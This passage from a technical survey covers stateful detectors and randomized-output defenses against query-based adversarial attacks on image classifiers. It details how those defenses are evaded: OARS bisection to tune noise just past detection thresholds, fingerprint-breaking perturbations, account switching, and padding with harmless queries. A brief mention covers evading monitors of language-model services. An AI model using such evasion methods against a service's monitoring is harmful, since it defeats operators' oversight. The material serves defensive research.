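PIHA, which Seok-Hwan Choi and colleagues published in 2023, also uses one store for all accounts and rejects matching queries. Unlike Blacklight, it uses a perceptual hash. To compute the hash, PIHA blurs the image slightly, keeps only the hue of each pixel, adds up the hues in blocks of 7×7 pixels, and records how each block's total compares with those of its neighbours. A query matches if its hash is almost identical to a stored one, whereas Blacklight needs only about half of the hashes to match.

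In tests by Feng and colleagues, PIHA was weaker than Blacklight against standard attacks. Square Attack fooled an ImageNet classifier behind PIHA on 28 percent of images, using an average of three queries. NES succeeded on 14 percent, after an average of 9,283 queries without a match. Neither attack succeeded against Blacklight.

### False alarms

Legitimate users sometimes send nearly identical queries too. Someone may upload a burst of photographs, a security camera may send stills of the same empty corridor, and thousands of people may share the same joke.

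Li and colleagues tested some of these cases. Blacklight wrongly rejected 0.37 percent of a million ImageNet photographs. The average rate was the same for Flickr photographs that shared a search term, with rates for individual terms ranging from 0.03 percent for "fly" to 1.01 percent for "snail". On frames from YouTube videos of celebrities, the rate was 1.74 percent.

These rates leave out exact re-uploads because the researchers removed identical images before testing. They removed an average of 1,036 pictures per Flickr search term, about 1.3 percent of the total, and 33,227 of the 587,137 video frames. Blacklight would have rejected all of these, raising the overall rates to about 1.7 percent for Flickr and 7 percent for video. An operator could avoid these rejections by returning the stored answer for an exact copy, which tells an attacker nothing new. But this wouldn't work for pictures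 that an app has resized or compressed again, which people often share, because they are no longer identical.

Even a low false-positive rate is a problem on a large platform. Feng and colleagues measured a rate of 0.2 percent for Blacklight on about a million small images. Facebook received around 300 million photographs a day in 2012, and at that volume the same rate would mean 600,000 wrong rejections daily. The true number would probably be higher, because Blacklight would compare each upload with up to 300 million stored images instead of a million.

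Most rejections might also be mistakes. If one upload in 100,000 belonged to an attack, there would be 3,000 attack queries a day compared with those 600,000 false alarms. Only about 1 rejection in 200 would be correct, so a rejection would not justify banning an account.

Li and colleagues chose rejection partly because they think false alarms would then affect users little. This seems too optimistic for a photo-sharing site. A user who tries again with the same picture will fail again, because the image it resembles stays in the store until the next reset.

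Some datasets are much harder for these detectors than others. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues found that a later detector wrongly matched 91 percent of photographs of one speed-limit sign, and 32 percent with a stricter threshold. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes such errors to comparing queries one pair at a time. Narrower bins reduce Blacklight's false alarms, but *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* reports that Blacklight then catches fewer attack queries.

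All of these results come from researchers' tests, not from a provider's live traffic. In 2023, Feng and colleagues described stateful detectors as candidates for future deployment. The Google Cloud quotas mentioned earlier don't involve comparing images.

### The tradeoff between detection and false alarms

An operator can catch more attack queries by accepting weaker matches, but this also causes more false alarms. When Feng and colleagues lowered the share of matching hashes that Blacklight requires from 50 to 30 percent, its false positive rate rose from 0.2 to 0.9 percent.

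Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tried to prove how good this tradeoff can be. Their first model is a best case for the defender, with natural images clustered around evenly spaced points. The detector rounds every pixel value to the nearest whole number, which makes each bin one unit wide, and records a match only if all the rounded values agree. The attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation β to each of an image's d values. If F is the false positive rate and D is the share of attack queries detected, then

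$$D \le 1-\left(2-2\Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)\right)^d(1-F)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Lowering F lowers the limit on D, as expected.

The formula is correct but almost useless for real images. The term raised to the power d is the probability that the noise moves every value out of its bin, although moving one is enough to escape an exact match. With thousands of values, that probability is practically zero and the formula allows 100 percent detection. Replacing it with the probability that at least one value moves gives a much stricter limit:

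$$D \le 1-\left(1-\left(2\Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)-1\right)^d\right)(1-F)$$

For a CIFAR-10 image and noise a quarter as wide as a bin, the detector's rate of catching attacks, D, can hardly exceed its rate of rejecting innocent users, F. This helps explain why Blacklight accepts partial matches.

The second theorem covers detectors with a distance threshold. It assumes that the distance between two images' features is always between K_L and K_U times the distance between the images themselves. If M is the average distance between two natural images and δ is the attacker's noise, the result is equivalent to

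$$D \le P\left[\|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-F}\right]$$

This limits detection only if the noise is about as large as the distance between two unrelated images. The measurements behind Blacklight showed that real attacks use much less noise, so the theorem doesn't rule out a detector that catches nearly all of them with few false alarms.

Its assumptions also fit real systems badly. If K_L is above zero, no two images can have the same features, which rules out any compact fingerprint. Hooda and colleagues acknowledge that neither Blacklight nor PIHA meets the continuity condition. F is the rate for a single pair of images, so keeping wrong rejections to 0.2 percent with 300 million stored images would require an F of about 1 in 150 billion.

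Their experiments are more informative than the theorems. They added noise to images from two datasets and measured how often Blacklight and PIHA matched the noisy image to the original at many thresholds. More noise always worsened the tradeoff, and on ImageNet both detectors did poorly once β exceeded 0.01. PIHA did better than Blacklight on the smaller images but worse against real attacks, so a detector's ability to catch random noise imperfectly predicts its ability to stop an attack.

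More noise also hindered the attacker, because gradients estimated from noisier queries pointed in worse directions and following them made less progress towards a wrong label.

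## Attacks that adapt to query detection, and the defenses built in reply

To get past stateful detection, an attacker has to send queries that don't resemble each other but still give information about one image. These aims conflict, because the more the attacker disguises a query, the less information its answer gives about the original image. The attacks below differ mainly in how they find a disguise just strong enough to avoid detection.

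### Query blinding

Chen, Carlini and Wagner described query blinding, an early method of evading detection, together with their 2019 detector. The attacker sends a disguised version x′ of an image x, then estimates the model's answer for x from its answer for x′. The attacker usually disguises each query with a different random rotation, shift, zoom or layer of noise.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether darkening a few pixels lowers the model's score from 0.912 to 0.911. If the attacker rotates the first query by 7 degrees and the second by 3, the scores might be 0.87 and 0.90, and the difference would come from the rotations rather than the pixels. Using the same rotation for both queries would remove this error, but then the detector would match them. Smaller rotations distort the scores less but also make the queries easier to match.

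Feng and colleagues tested blinding with rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts and zooms of up to 10 percent. Against Blacklight and PIHA, the two detectors that keep one store for all accounts, blinded versions of five standard attacks succeeded on at most 2 percent of images. Square Attack succeeded on up to 35 percent, but its successes took only about two queries, so the stripes it starts with and the blinding were probably enough to change the label with almost no search.

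*Query Provenance Analysis* reports much higher success rates in a few cases. On face photographs behind Blacklight, a blinded Boundary Attack succeeded 96 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent in the earlier test. Feng's group ended a blinded attack at its first rejection, which may partly explain the gap. When they let the attacker replace rejected queries instead, the same attack succeeded on 54 percent of images.

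### How OARS uses rejections

In OARS (oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling), which Feng and colleagues published in 2023, the attacker measures how much disguise a query needs, whereas an attacker using blinding has to guess. Each time the service answers or rejects a query, the attacker learns whether that query was different enough from the earlier ones.

Blacklight's threshold is easy to find because small changes to a query greatly alter its fingerprint. On small images, a window of 20 pixel values still matches only if every value stays in its 50-step bin. If every value changes by one step, about 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent, of the windows still match, and so does the query. With a two-step change, only about 0.96²⁰, or 44 percent, still match, which is less than the half that Blacklight requires. In an experiment with NES, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found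 a similarly abrupt change when they doubled the noise setting from 0.005 to 0.010. Blacklight's detection rate fell from 95.8 to 3.9 percent, and the attack's success rate rose from 1.5 to 94.5 percent.

An OARS attacker uses bisection to find how much noise its queries need to keep the rejection rate acceptably low. In the invented example below, the attacker starts with a typical noise size between 0 and 8 brightness steps, sends 20 noisy queries per round, and accepts a rejection rate of up to 5 percent.

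| Round | Remaining range | Noise tested | Queries rejected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–8 | 4 | 0 of 20 (0%) | Enough noise, so try less |
| 2 | 0–4 | 2 | 12 of 20 (60%) | Too little |
| 3 | 2–4 | 3 | 1 of 20 (5%) | Enough, so try less |
| 4 | 2–3 | 2.5 | 5 of 20 (25%) | Too little |

After 80 queries, the attacker knows that the edge lies between 2.5 and 3 steps and chooses 3. In tests with NES, Feng's group used ten rounds of 20 queries.

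The attacker then runs the ordinary attack with this amount of noise. The service will still reject an occasional query, and when it does, the attacker tries again with another random direction. If too few queries get through, the attacker estimates the gradient from the ones that did. Hooda and colleagues found that noisier queries give less accurate gradients, so the estimates are worse than in an attack on an undefended service. Bisection limits this loss by keeping the extra noise close to the minimum.

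The other parts of an attack need similar changes:

- **Taking a step.** The attacker bisects on the step size as well, to find the smallest step that avoids a match. If the service still rejects the new image, the attacker tries a step in a different estimated direction.
- **Locating the boundary.** Each query in an ordinary binary search is closer to the previous one than the last pair were, so the later ones match. The attacker stops the search earlier and accepts a less precise position.
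- **Random search.** In Square Attack, the attacker adds several squares at once instead of one, and bisects to find the smallest number that avoids a match.

An attacker can use OARS without knowing which detector the operator uses, or whether there is one, but needs sensible starting ranges for the bisection. Feng's group chose these once for each attack and dataset, which took about 1,000 queries and less than 15 minutes each time.

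### What OARS achieved

Feng and colleagues applied OARS to six attacks and limited each to 100,000 queries. The table gives the success rate on 100 images and, in brackets, the average number of queries in successful attacks. QEBA is a version of HopSkipJumpAttack that searches fewer dimensions.

| Attack | Goal | CIFAR-10, Blacklight | CIFAR-10, PIHA | ImageNet, Blacklight | ImageNet, PIHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
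| NES | Chosen label | 99% (1,540) | 83% (1,646) | 100% (10,551) | 92% (8,578) |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label | 93% (218) | 99% (191) | 84% (173) | 87% (203) |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Chosen label | 82% (1,615) | 76% (2,811) | 50% (27,620) | 91% (29,998) |
| QEBA | Chosen label | 98% (1,294) | 95% (1,384) | 50% (37,924) | 96% (22,947) |
| SurFree | Any wrong label | 81% (145) | 67% (155) | 93% (1,006) | 100% (1,892) |
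| Boundary Attack | Any wrong label | 98% (3,302) | 90% (915) | 38% (4,262) | 46% (1,278) |

Without OARS, all of these attacks failed completely against Blacklight. A repeat of the OARS test with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images gave success rates of 83 to 99 percent, so the small samples in the earlier test don't explain the result.

Blacklight still gave some protection on ImageNet when the attacker saw only labels. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on every ImageNet image against a classifier without a detector, using an average of 13,237 queries. Adding Blacklight halved the success rate and doubled the number of queries. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could avoid most of this difficulty by using SurFree.

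Replacing rejected queries, without bisection, raised SurFree's success rate against Blacklight on ImageNet from 0 to 71 percent. It did not help NES, HopSkipJumpAttack or QEBA, because they estimate gradients from many images very close to one point, and the replacements also match earlier queries until the attacker increases the noise.

The method also works outside image classification, though less convincingly. Blacklight stops the ordinary version of TextFooler, the synonym attack, but Feng's group added and removed spaces and words until each query was different enough from the original to avoid a match. This attack succeeded 78 percent of the time. It had to alter an average of 20 percent of the words, which a reader would probably notice.

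They estimate that, at $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, the detectors add between $1 and $18 to the cost of an adversarial example, with the largest increase for HopSkipJumpAttack on ImageNet. This estimate assumes that a rejection carries no further penalty, as with Blacklight and PIHA. If rejections counted as strikes against an account, the 18 rejections in the bisection example would cost $1.80 at the earlier price of $1 for an account that lasts ten strikes. Customers whose photographs happened to match would also receive strikes.

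### Adjustments that didn't stop it

A defender can respond by rejecting weaker matches, though this causes more false alarms. When Feng and colleagues lowered the share of hashes that has to match in Blacklight from 50 to 30 percent, every OARS attack they tested still succeeded on more than 63 percent of CIFAR-10 images, because the bisection ended at a larger amount of noise.

They also tried four other combinations of window length and bin width, each with a threshold that kept the false positive rate at 0.2 percent. Every attack succeeded at least 80 percent of the time against each combination. Replacing Blacklight's fingerprint with a perceptual hash worked no better. NES with OARS succeeded on 96 percent of images when the detector used PDQ and 99 percent when it used PHash, another common hash.

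Combining Blacklight with PIHA helped a little. On CIFAR-10, attack success rates against the pair ranged from 63 percent for SurFree to 95 percent for Square Attack. The attacker needs no new method, because a rejection from either detector looks the same and the bisection finds the amount of noise that gets past both. The combination also exposes ordinary users to false alarms from both detectors.

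Returning random answers instead of rejections, which the next section discusses, would at least make the threshold harder to find.

### Evading Blacklight without long probing

Two papers from 2026 describe attackers who skip the bisection because they already know how Blacklight compares images.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes an attack that exploits the difference between the similarity the operator wants to detect and Blacklight's quick approximation of it. Two nearly identical images can have few windows in common, because changing one value is enough to change a window's hash. The attacker therefore divides the row of pixel values into blocks as long as Blacklight's window, picks one value at random in each block, and raises or lowers it by the width of a bin.

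The attack changes about 154 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Roughly a sixth of the overlapping windows would contain none of the changed values, which is less than the half required for a match. Blacklight's secret salt doesn't prevent this because it only hides where each bin begins, and changing a value by a full bin width moves it into another bin wherever the edges are. Changing the values by half a bin width worked about 65 percent of the time.

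The attacker has to find the window length and bin width by trial and error, though the recommended settings are public. The paper combines the trick with Boundary Attack and reports that it evaded Blacklight at the recommended settings, but shows only one finished image. This result is good evidence of a flaw in the fingerprint, but it doesn't establish how often the whole attack would succeed.

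Liu and colleagues give better evidence for a simpler method. Successive queries in their label-only attack differ only where the attacker has reversed the pixel shifts, so the windows elsewhere in the image match. In the version for Blacklight, they add random noise to the pattern of shifts before each query, which spreads small differences across the whole image.

In tests on ImageNet, the attacker had up to 100 queries and only needed to cause some wrong label, but an attack counted as a failure as soon as Blacklight detected it. Without the noise, Blacklight detected about 77 percent of the attacks, and 22 to 25 percent succeeded. With the noise, it detected none, and 41 to 43 percent succeeded, using about 40 queries on average. Most of the other label-only attacks in the same test never succeeded.

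### Detectors that use more than similarity

Three later detectors keep some form of similarity check but add another signal. The results in the table come from tests by each detector's own developers.

| Source | Added signal | Success rate of OARS | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) | Many weak resemblances, added together | 4% on average | 0.04% of ordinary queries |
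| Park and colleagues (2025) | The angle between successive changes | 0–5% | 0–18% of images, depending on how similar they are |
| *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) | Patterns over time in the model's scores | 0%, in a test of the similarity check alone | None of 300 harmless sequences on each dataset |

### Adding up weak resemblances

OARS keeps each query just outside the threshold for a match, but the attacker still sends hundreds of somewhat similar queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* describes QPA, a detector that looks for groups of such queries.

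When a query arrives, QPA finds the most similar earlier query and links the two, unless their similarity is low enough to be common among unrelated photographs. Each connected group gets a score equal to the sum of the similarities along its links. Suppose a service rejects pairs with a similarity of 0.8 or more, and an attacker keeps each query's similarity to its closest earlier query at 0.6. The service rejects none of the pairs, but 50 such queries form a group with 49 links and a score of 29.4. Two holiday photographs with a similarity of 0.7 form a group with a score of only 0.7.

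QPA then uses a statistical test to find groups whose scores are far above the rest, and passes these to a small neural network that examines how the links are arranged. Attack queries typically fan out around one image while the attacker estimates a gradient, then fan out around the next. Without the network, the false positive rate in one set of tests rose from practically zero to 5.3 percent.

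Attacks using OARS succeeded 78 percent of the time against Blacklight and 88 percent against PIHA, compared with 4 percent against QPA. QPA's worst results were on CIFAR-10, where Square Attack succeeded on 20 percent of images and QEBA on 18 percent. Some of those attacks finished within ten queries, and QPA only checks groups of about 15 or more queries.

Its false positive rate is low, but the test was fairly easy. The ordinary queries were photographs from standard datasets, without the bursts and re-shared pictures that cause false positives on a real platform, and the attacks running alongside them didn't use OARS. Even at 0.04 percent, the 300 million daily uploads in the earlier example would produce 120,000 false alarms a day.

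Like Blacklight, QPA clears its store daily, so an attacker could wait for each reset. At about 20 queries a day, an average attack would take 333 days. However, one of the recent 20-query attacks on labelling services might take a day, or finish before QPA reacts.

No outside group seems to have published an attack on QPA. Its developers tested it against blinding and OARS, which both aim to keep individual pairs of queries from matching. They acknowledge that future attacks might avoid producing the groups QPA relies on.

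### The direction of successive changes

Park and colleagues compare the changes between queries instead of the queries themselves. For three successive queries, their detector, GWAD, computes

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\delta_1\cdot\delta_2}{\|\delta_1\|\,\|\delta_2\|},\qquad \delta_1=x_2-x_1,\quad \delta_2=x_3-x_2$$

where θ is the angle between the two changes. The attacks leave characteristic values. When an attacker uses HopSkipJumpAttack to estimate a direction, the three queries are x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where each u is a random direction of the same length ℓ. The changes are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost exactly perpendicular, so the only product that doesn't vanish is −u₂·u₂ = −ℓ². Each change has length √2 ℓ, and therefore

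$$\cos\theta\approx\frac{-\ell^2}{\sqrt2\,\ell\times\sqrt2\,\ell}=-0.5$$

The same calculation gives about −0.71 for NES, which sends its queries in pairs on opposite sides of x. Ordinary photographs give widely scattered values. GWAD collects the last 256 values in a histogram and uses a small neural network to classify whether it looks like an attack.

This explains why OARS fails against it. Increasing the noise increases ℓ, which cancels out of the formula, so the bisection doesn't help the attacker. The OARS versions of NES, HopSkipJumpAttack and QEBA never succeeded, and the OARS version of Square Attack succeeded 5 percent of the time. In the same tests, these four attacks succeeded 75 to 98 percent of the time against Blacklight.

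GWAD's false positive rate depends heavily on the images. It gave false alarms on 0.03 percent of shuffled ImageNet photographs and on none of the street scenes from a moving car. The rate was 1.3 percent for aerial infrared pictures and 18 percent for successive film frames of people's heads. Blacklight did worse on the film frames, at 25 percent, but neither rate would be acceptable for a service that checks video.

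Park's group also designed an adaptive attack against GWAD, which most developers of these detectors have not done for their own. An attacker who knows about GWAD can insert unrelated photographs between the attack queries to distort the angles it measures. Detection stayed perfect with up to 1.5 harmless queries per attack query, but fell to about 80 percent with two and almost zero with ten. Sign-OPT, a label-only attack, needs about 2,221 queries, so adding ten harmless ones for each would bring the total to 24,431. At $1.50 per thousand queries, this would raise the cost from about $3 to $37.

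The remedy is to screen out the harmless queries before computing the angles. The screen shrinks each query to 32×32 pixels, keeps only the outlines of objects, and discards the query if it doesn't resemble any of the last 100. This restored detection to more than 99 percent with ten harmless queries for each attack query. But the screen is a similarity check, so an attacker could try to evade it much as OARS evades Blacklight. An attacker might also put more than 100 unrelated pictures between attack queries, though this would take many more queries.

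As with QPA, outsiders don't seem to have published an attack on GWAD.

### Patterns in the scores

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026) describes a two-stage detector. The first stage groups similar queries using a modified version of Blacklight's fingerprint. The bins are 80 brightness steps wide instead of 50, so an attacker needs more noise to escape them. The detector also sometimes moves a value up to the next bin at random. Two similar queries may then fail to match by chance, which misleads an attacker who is bisecting. In the tests, OARS settled on too little noise to evade the detector.

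Wider bins catch more innocent near-copies, and the second stage is there to release them. It follows the score of one class, the model's label for the first query in the group, through all the later queries. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores tend to drift. Stills from a fixed camera should give scores that vary without a pattern. The detector measures the difference with the Ljung–Box test:

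$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

Here n is the number of scores, r_k is the correlation between scores that are k queries apart, and h is the largest gap considered. If a Q this large would arise by chance less than 2.5 percent of the time, the detector reports an attack. The operator can run this test even if customers receive only labels, because the model still computes the scores.

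In a test with 50-query sequences, the detector flagged all 100 attack sequences on each dataset and none of the 300 harmless ones, which were random photographs, noisy copies of one picture and camera stills. Blacklight wrongly flagged 197 of the harmless sequences on CIFAR-10 and 190 on ImageNet. The perfect score probably overstates the new detector's accuracy. With a threshold of 2.5 percent, a few harmless sequences should be flagged by chance, and about 2 percent were when the researchers were choosing the threshold. Real video may also be harder, since a person walking slowly past a camera could make the scores drift.

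The paper also reports a "false positive rate" of 0 percent on CIFAR-10 and 6 percent on ImageNet in a mixed stream of queries. This is the share of flagged queries that were harmless, not the share of harmless queries that the detector flagged. This share would be much higher on a real service, where attacks are rarer.

The evidence that the new detector stops OARS is the weakest of the three. The test covered two attacks, HopSkipJumpAttack and Boundary Attack, with 20 images from each dataset and only the first stage of the detector. Neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. But neither succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 either, although Feng's group had reported success rates of 82 and 98 percent for the same combinations. This version of OARS was apparently less effective, so its failure against the new detector is weaker evidence. The ImageNet comparison is more informative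 because the attacks did beat Blacklight there, on 35 and 55 percent of images.

The detector also took an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, which might be too late to stop the recent attacks that use the fewest queries. It has been public for only six months, so outsiders have had little time to look for weaknesses.

Blacklight's history is a reason for caution about all three. Its developers reported in 2022 that no attack succeeded against it, even with query blinding, but OARS defeated it the following year. An attack designed to evade one detector's threshold is a poor test of a detector that uses a different signal.

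### Linking queries from different accounts

A detector can recognise a sequence of queries only if it can tell which ones belong together. Grouping them by account is unreliable because attackers can switch between accounts.

Feng and colleagues describe a quick test of how a service groups queries. The attacker sends the same image from one account until the service rejects it or bans the account, then sends that image from a second account. If the service detects it at once, it keeps one store of past queries for all accounts. If not, it probably keeps a separate store for each account. Against the 2019 detector, the test takes about 50 queries and one extra account. An attacker who finds separate stores can switch accounts instead of using OARS. If the service banned accounts after fewer similar queries, the attacker would need more accounts, but the service would also ban many more innocent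 users.

GWAD has a particular difficulty here because it depends on the order of the queries. If the operator ran it separately for each account and waited for a full histogram of 256 values, an attacker could switch accounts just before that point. Sign-OPT's 2,221 queries would fit into nine accounts. If the operator ran it on all traffic together, other customers' pictures would fall between the attack queries. Ten harmless queries per attack query were enough to defeat GWAD without its screen, and a busy service would have far more than that, which the attacker wouldn't have to pay for.

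Blacklight, QPA and the 2026 detector avoid the problem by grouping queries by similarity rather than by account. The grouping is only as reliable as the similarity measure, which the attacks in this section try to defeat. When the queries themselves don't reliably show that they belong together, the problem may have no good solution. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor for a language-model service can't both stop persistent attackers and keep wrongful blocks rare if attackers can retry under identities that the operator can't link.

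## Changing or randomizing the model's answers

Stateful detectors have to work out which queries belong to the same attack. An operator can avoid that problem by altering the model's answers, so that an attacker learns less from each query no matter how many accounts they use. But the operator usually can't tell attackers from customers, so customers get altered answers too.

| What the operator does | Can the predicted label change? | Does it hinder label-only attacks? |
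|---|---|---|
| Withholds or rounds the scores | No | No |
| Adds random noise to the image | Yes | Yes |
| Adds random noise inside the model | Yes | Yes |
| Adds random noise to the final scores | Yes | Somewhat |
| Multiplies the final scores by a random factor | No | No |
| Reshapes the final scores by a fixed rule | Almost never | No |

### Withholding and rounding scores

The simplest option is to return only the label. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, say that label-only attacks need thousands of queries, compared with dozens for attacks that use scores. As noted earlier, newer label-only attacks have closed much of that gap for attackers who accept any wrong label. Withholding scores probably still helps against targeted attacks. But it also deprives customers of confidence scores that help them judge when the model may be wrong.

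Rounding the returned scores gives partial protection. If a service rounds to two decimal places, an attacker can't see a score fall from 0.912 to 0.911. The attacker can respond by making larger changes to the input, or by sending many slightly noisy copies and averaging the rounded scores, since the mix of 0.91s and 0.92s helps the attacker estimate the missing digit. Rounding should work best when the model is very confident, because the service returns 1.00 for both 0.996 and 0.9999 and the attacker can't see the difference.

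### Random noise in the image

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh random noise to every image before the model classifies it. An attacker who estimates a gradient normally compares f(x + μu) with f(x). With the defense in place, the estimate from one direction becomes

$$\hat g=\frac{f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-f(x+\nu v_2)}{\mu}\,u$$

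where μ is the size of the attacker's change, ν is the size of the operator's noise, and v₁ and v₂ are random directions that the attacker can't see. If ν is much larger than μ, the difference mostly reflects the operator's noise.

Qin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the expected number of queries. The bound is proportional to (ν/μ + 0.707)². This factor is 1.707² ≈ 2.9 when ν equals μ, and 5.707² ≈ 32.6, about eleven times as large, when ν is five times μ.

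The bound is an upper limit on how many queries an attack needs, so raising it doesn't prove that the attack needs more. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) makes this objection and points out that a defender would want a lower bound.

The attacker also chooses μ. When Qin and colleagues set both μ and ν to 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. But a larger μ makes the gradient estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1 to 22.8 percent. The operator therefore wants ν to exceed any μ that is still useful to the attacker, but more noise also causes more mistakes on ordinary images.

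*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) measured this drawback for a similar defense that takes one line of code. Noise of 0.02 is about five brightness steps.

| Noise size | Accuracy, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 76.1% |
| 0.001 | 91.3% | 76.1% |
| 0.01 | 90.6% | 75.5% |
| 0.02 | 87.6% | 73.9% |

Fine-tuning the model on noisy images lets it tolerate more noise. Qin and colleagues used this to raise ν from 0.02 to 0.05 while losing only another 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy.

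The defense was less effective when the attacker could tune μ and repeat queries. With ν at 0.02, Square Attack still succeeded on 88 percent of CIFAR-10 images and 90 percent of ImageNet images. With fine-tuning and ν at 0.05, it succeeded on 62 and 85 percent, respectively. Noise worked best on a model already made robust by adversarial training, where it cut Square Attack's success rate on ImageNet from 84 to 61 percent, but that model's ordinary accuracy was only 58 percent.

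### Averaging repeated answers

Attackers usually counter random noise by repeating each query M times and averaging the scores, which divides the variance of the noise by M.

Repeats use up the query budget, so they help some attacks more than others. In tests by Qin and colleagues with a limit of 10,000 queries, ten repeats lowered Square Attack's failure rate on ImageNet from 35 to 17 percent. NES did slightly worse with repeats because it had fewer queries left for taking steps. Even with ten times the budget, NES failed on 69 percent of images. But its μ was only a twentieth of ν, a poor choice for an attacker, and with tuned settings and a different network it failed on 25 percent.

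Byun and colleagues argue that averaging may never recover the true score, because a neural network isn't linear. Suppose a model adds up the squares of all 150,528 values in an image. For an image of zeros the true answer is 0, but if noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to each value, the average answer is 150,528 × 0.01² ≈ 15. The mathematics is right, but the objection matters little in practice, because the attacker needs to fool the service as it runs, with the noise, and the average answer describes that noisy service.

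An operator could defeat simple averaging by storing each answer and returning it whenever the same query is repeated. The attacker would then have to change a pixel or two in each query, which produces the near-copies that stateful detectors look for.

### Noise inside the model and random scaling

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add noise to the model's hidden layers instead. They analyse how often this makes an attacker keep a harmful change or discard a helpful one. If the model is roughly linear over small changes, the probability works out as

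$$P(\text{wrong choice})=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt R},\qquad R=\frac{2\nu}{\mu}\cdot\frac{\|\nabla_h\|^2}{\|\nabla_x\|^2}$$

Here ν and μ are the variances of the operator's and attacker's noise. The two gradients measure how strongly the model's margin for the correct class responds to changes in the hidden layer and in the image, respectively. The attacker chooses wrongly 25 percent of the time when R is 1 and 47 percent when R is 100. The probability never exceeds 50 percent, so noise can at most reduce the attacker to guessing at random. Averaging M answers for each image divides R by M, so when R is 100, averaging 100 answers would lower the error rate from 47 percent to 25.

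Nguyen and colleagues found that the ratio of gradients rose as an image moved towards a wrong label, which should strengthen the defense during an attack. Their analysis assumes that the noise doesn't change the model's average answer. If that is true, an attacker can recover the original scores by averaging enough answers.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) randomizes the scores without changing the label. It multiplies all of the model's logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, by the same random positive number m, which keeps the classes in the same order. With two classes whose logits differ by 1, the top class gets a probability of 62 percent when m is 0.5 and 99.3 percent when m is 5.

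The comparison of these defenses used a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 images and ran Square Attack for up to 1,000 steps, with 1, 5 or 10 queries per step.

| Defense | Accuracy lost | Success, 1 query per step | Success, 5 queries | Success, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image noise of 0.01 | 0.8 points | 57% | 77% | 83% |
| Image noise of 0.02 | 3.4 points | 57% | 67% | 74% |
| Noise in a hidden layer | 0.6 points | 59% | 67% | 72% |
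| Noise added to logits | 0.4 points | 57% | 66% | 70% |
| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | None | 40% | 51% | 55% |
| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | None | 36% | 41% | 43% |

Random scaling did best, but averaging is probably the wrong attack to test it with. Suppose the three highest logits are 5, 3 and 1. After scaling by a random factor m, the gaps between the first and the other two are 2m and 4m, so their ratio is 0.5 whatever m is. An attacker can calculate these gaps from the logarithms of the returned probabilities. The ratio reaches zero exactly when the second class's logit equals the first's, so the attacker can try to lower the ratio instead of the score. This takes no extra queries, but the service has to return at least three scores with enough decimal places.

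### Scores that point the wrong way

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), the defense that Chen and colleagues proposed, misleads the attacker by a fixed rule instead of noise. It works on the margin L, the gap between the two highest logits. The label changes when the margin reaches zero, so an attacker keeps any change to the image that lowers it. AAA divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the direction of change within each:

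$$D(L)=2\left\lfloor \frac{L}{\tau}\right\rfloor\tau+\tau-L$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With τ at 6, the service reports these margins:

| True margin | 7 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported margin | 11 | 11.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 5.9 |

An attacker who lowers the true margin from 7 to 6.1 sees the reported margin rise and discards the change. If a lucky change lowers the true margin from 7 to 5.9, the reported margin falls to 0.1. After that, almost every change that lowers the true margin further appears to raise it.

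The service adjusts the logits to match the reported margin while keeping the top class's confidence close to a realistic value. This increased the time per image by about 14 percent. In a test on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity bound of 8/255, 2,500 queries of Square Attack reduced an undefended model's accuracy to 0.1 percent. Accuracy under the same attack was 80.6 percent with AAA and 67.4 percent with adversarial training.

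An obvious counterattack is to search in the opposite direction and keep changes that raise the reported margin. When Chen and colleagues tried this, accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.4 to 57.3 percent. They then replaced the sawtooth with a smooth wave. This version, called AAA-sine, lost only about 2 points of accuracy to the same attack.

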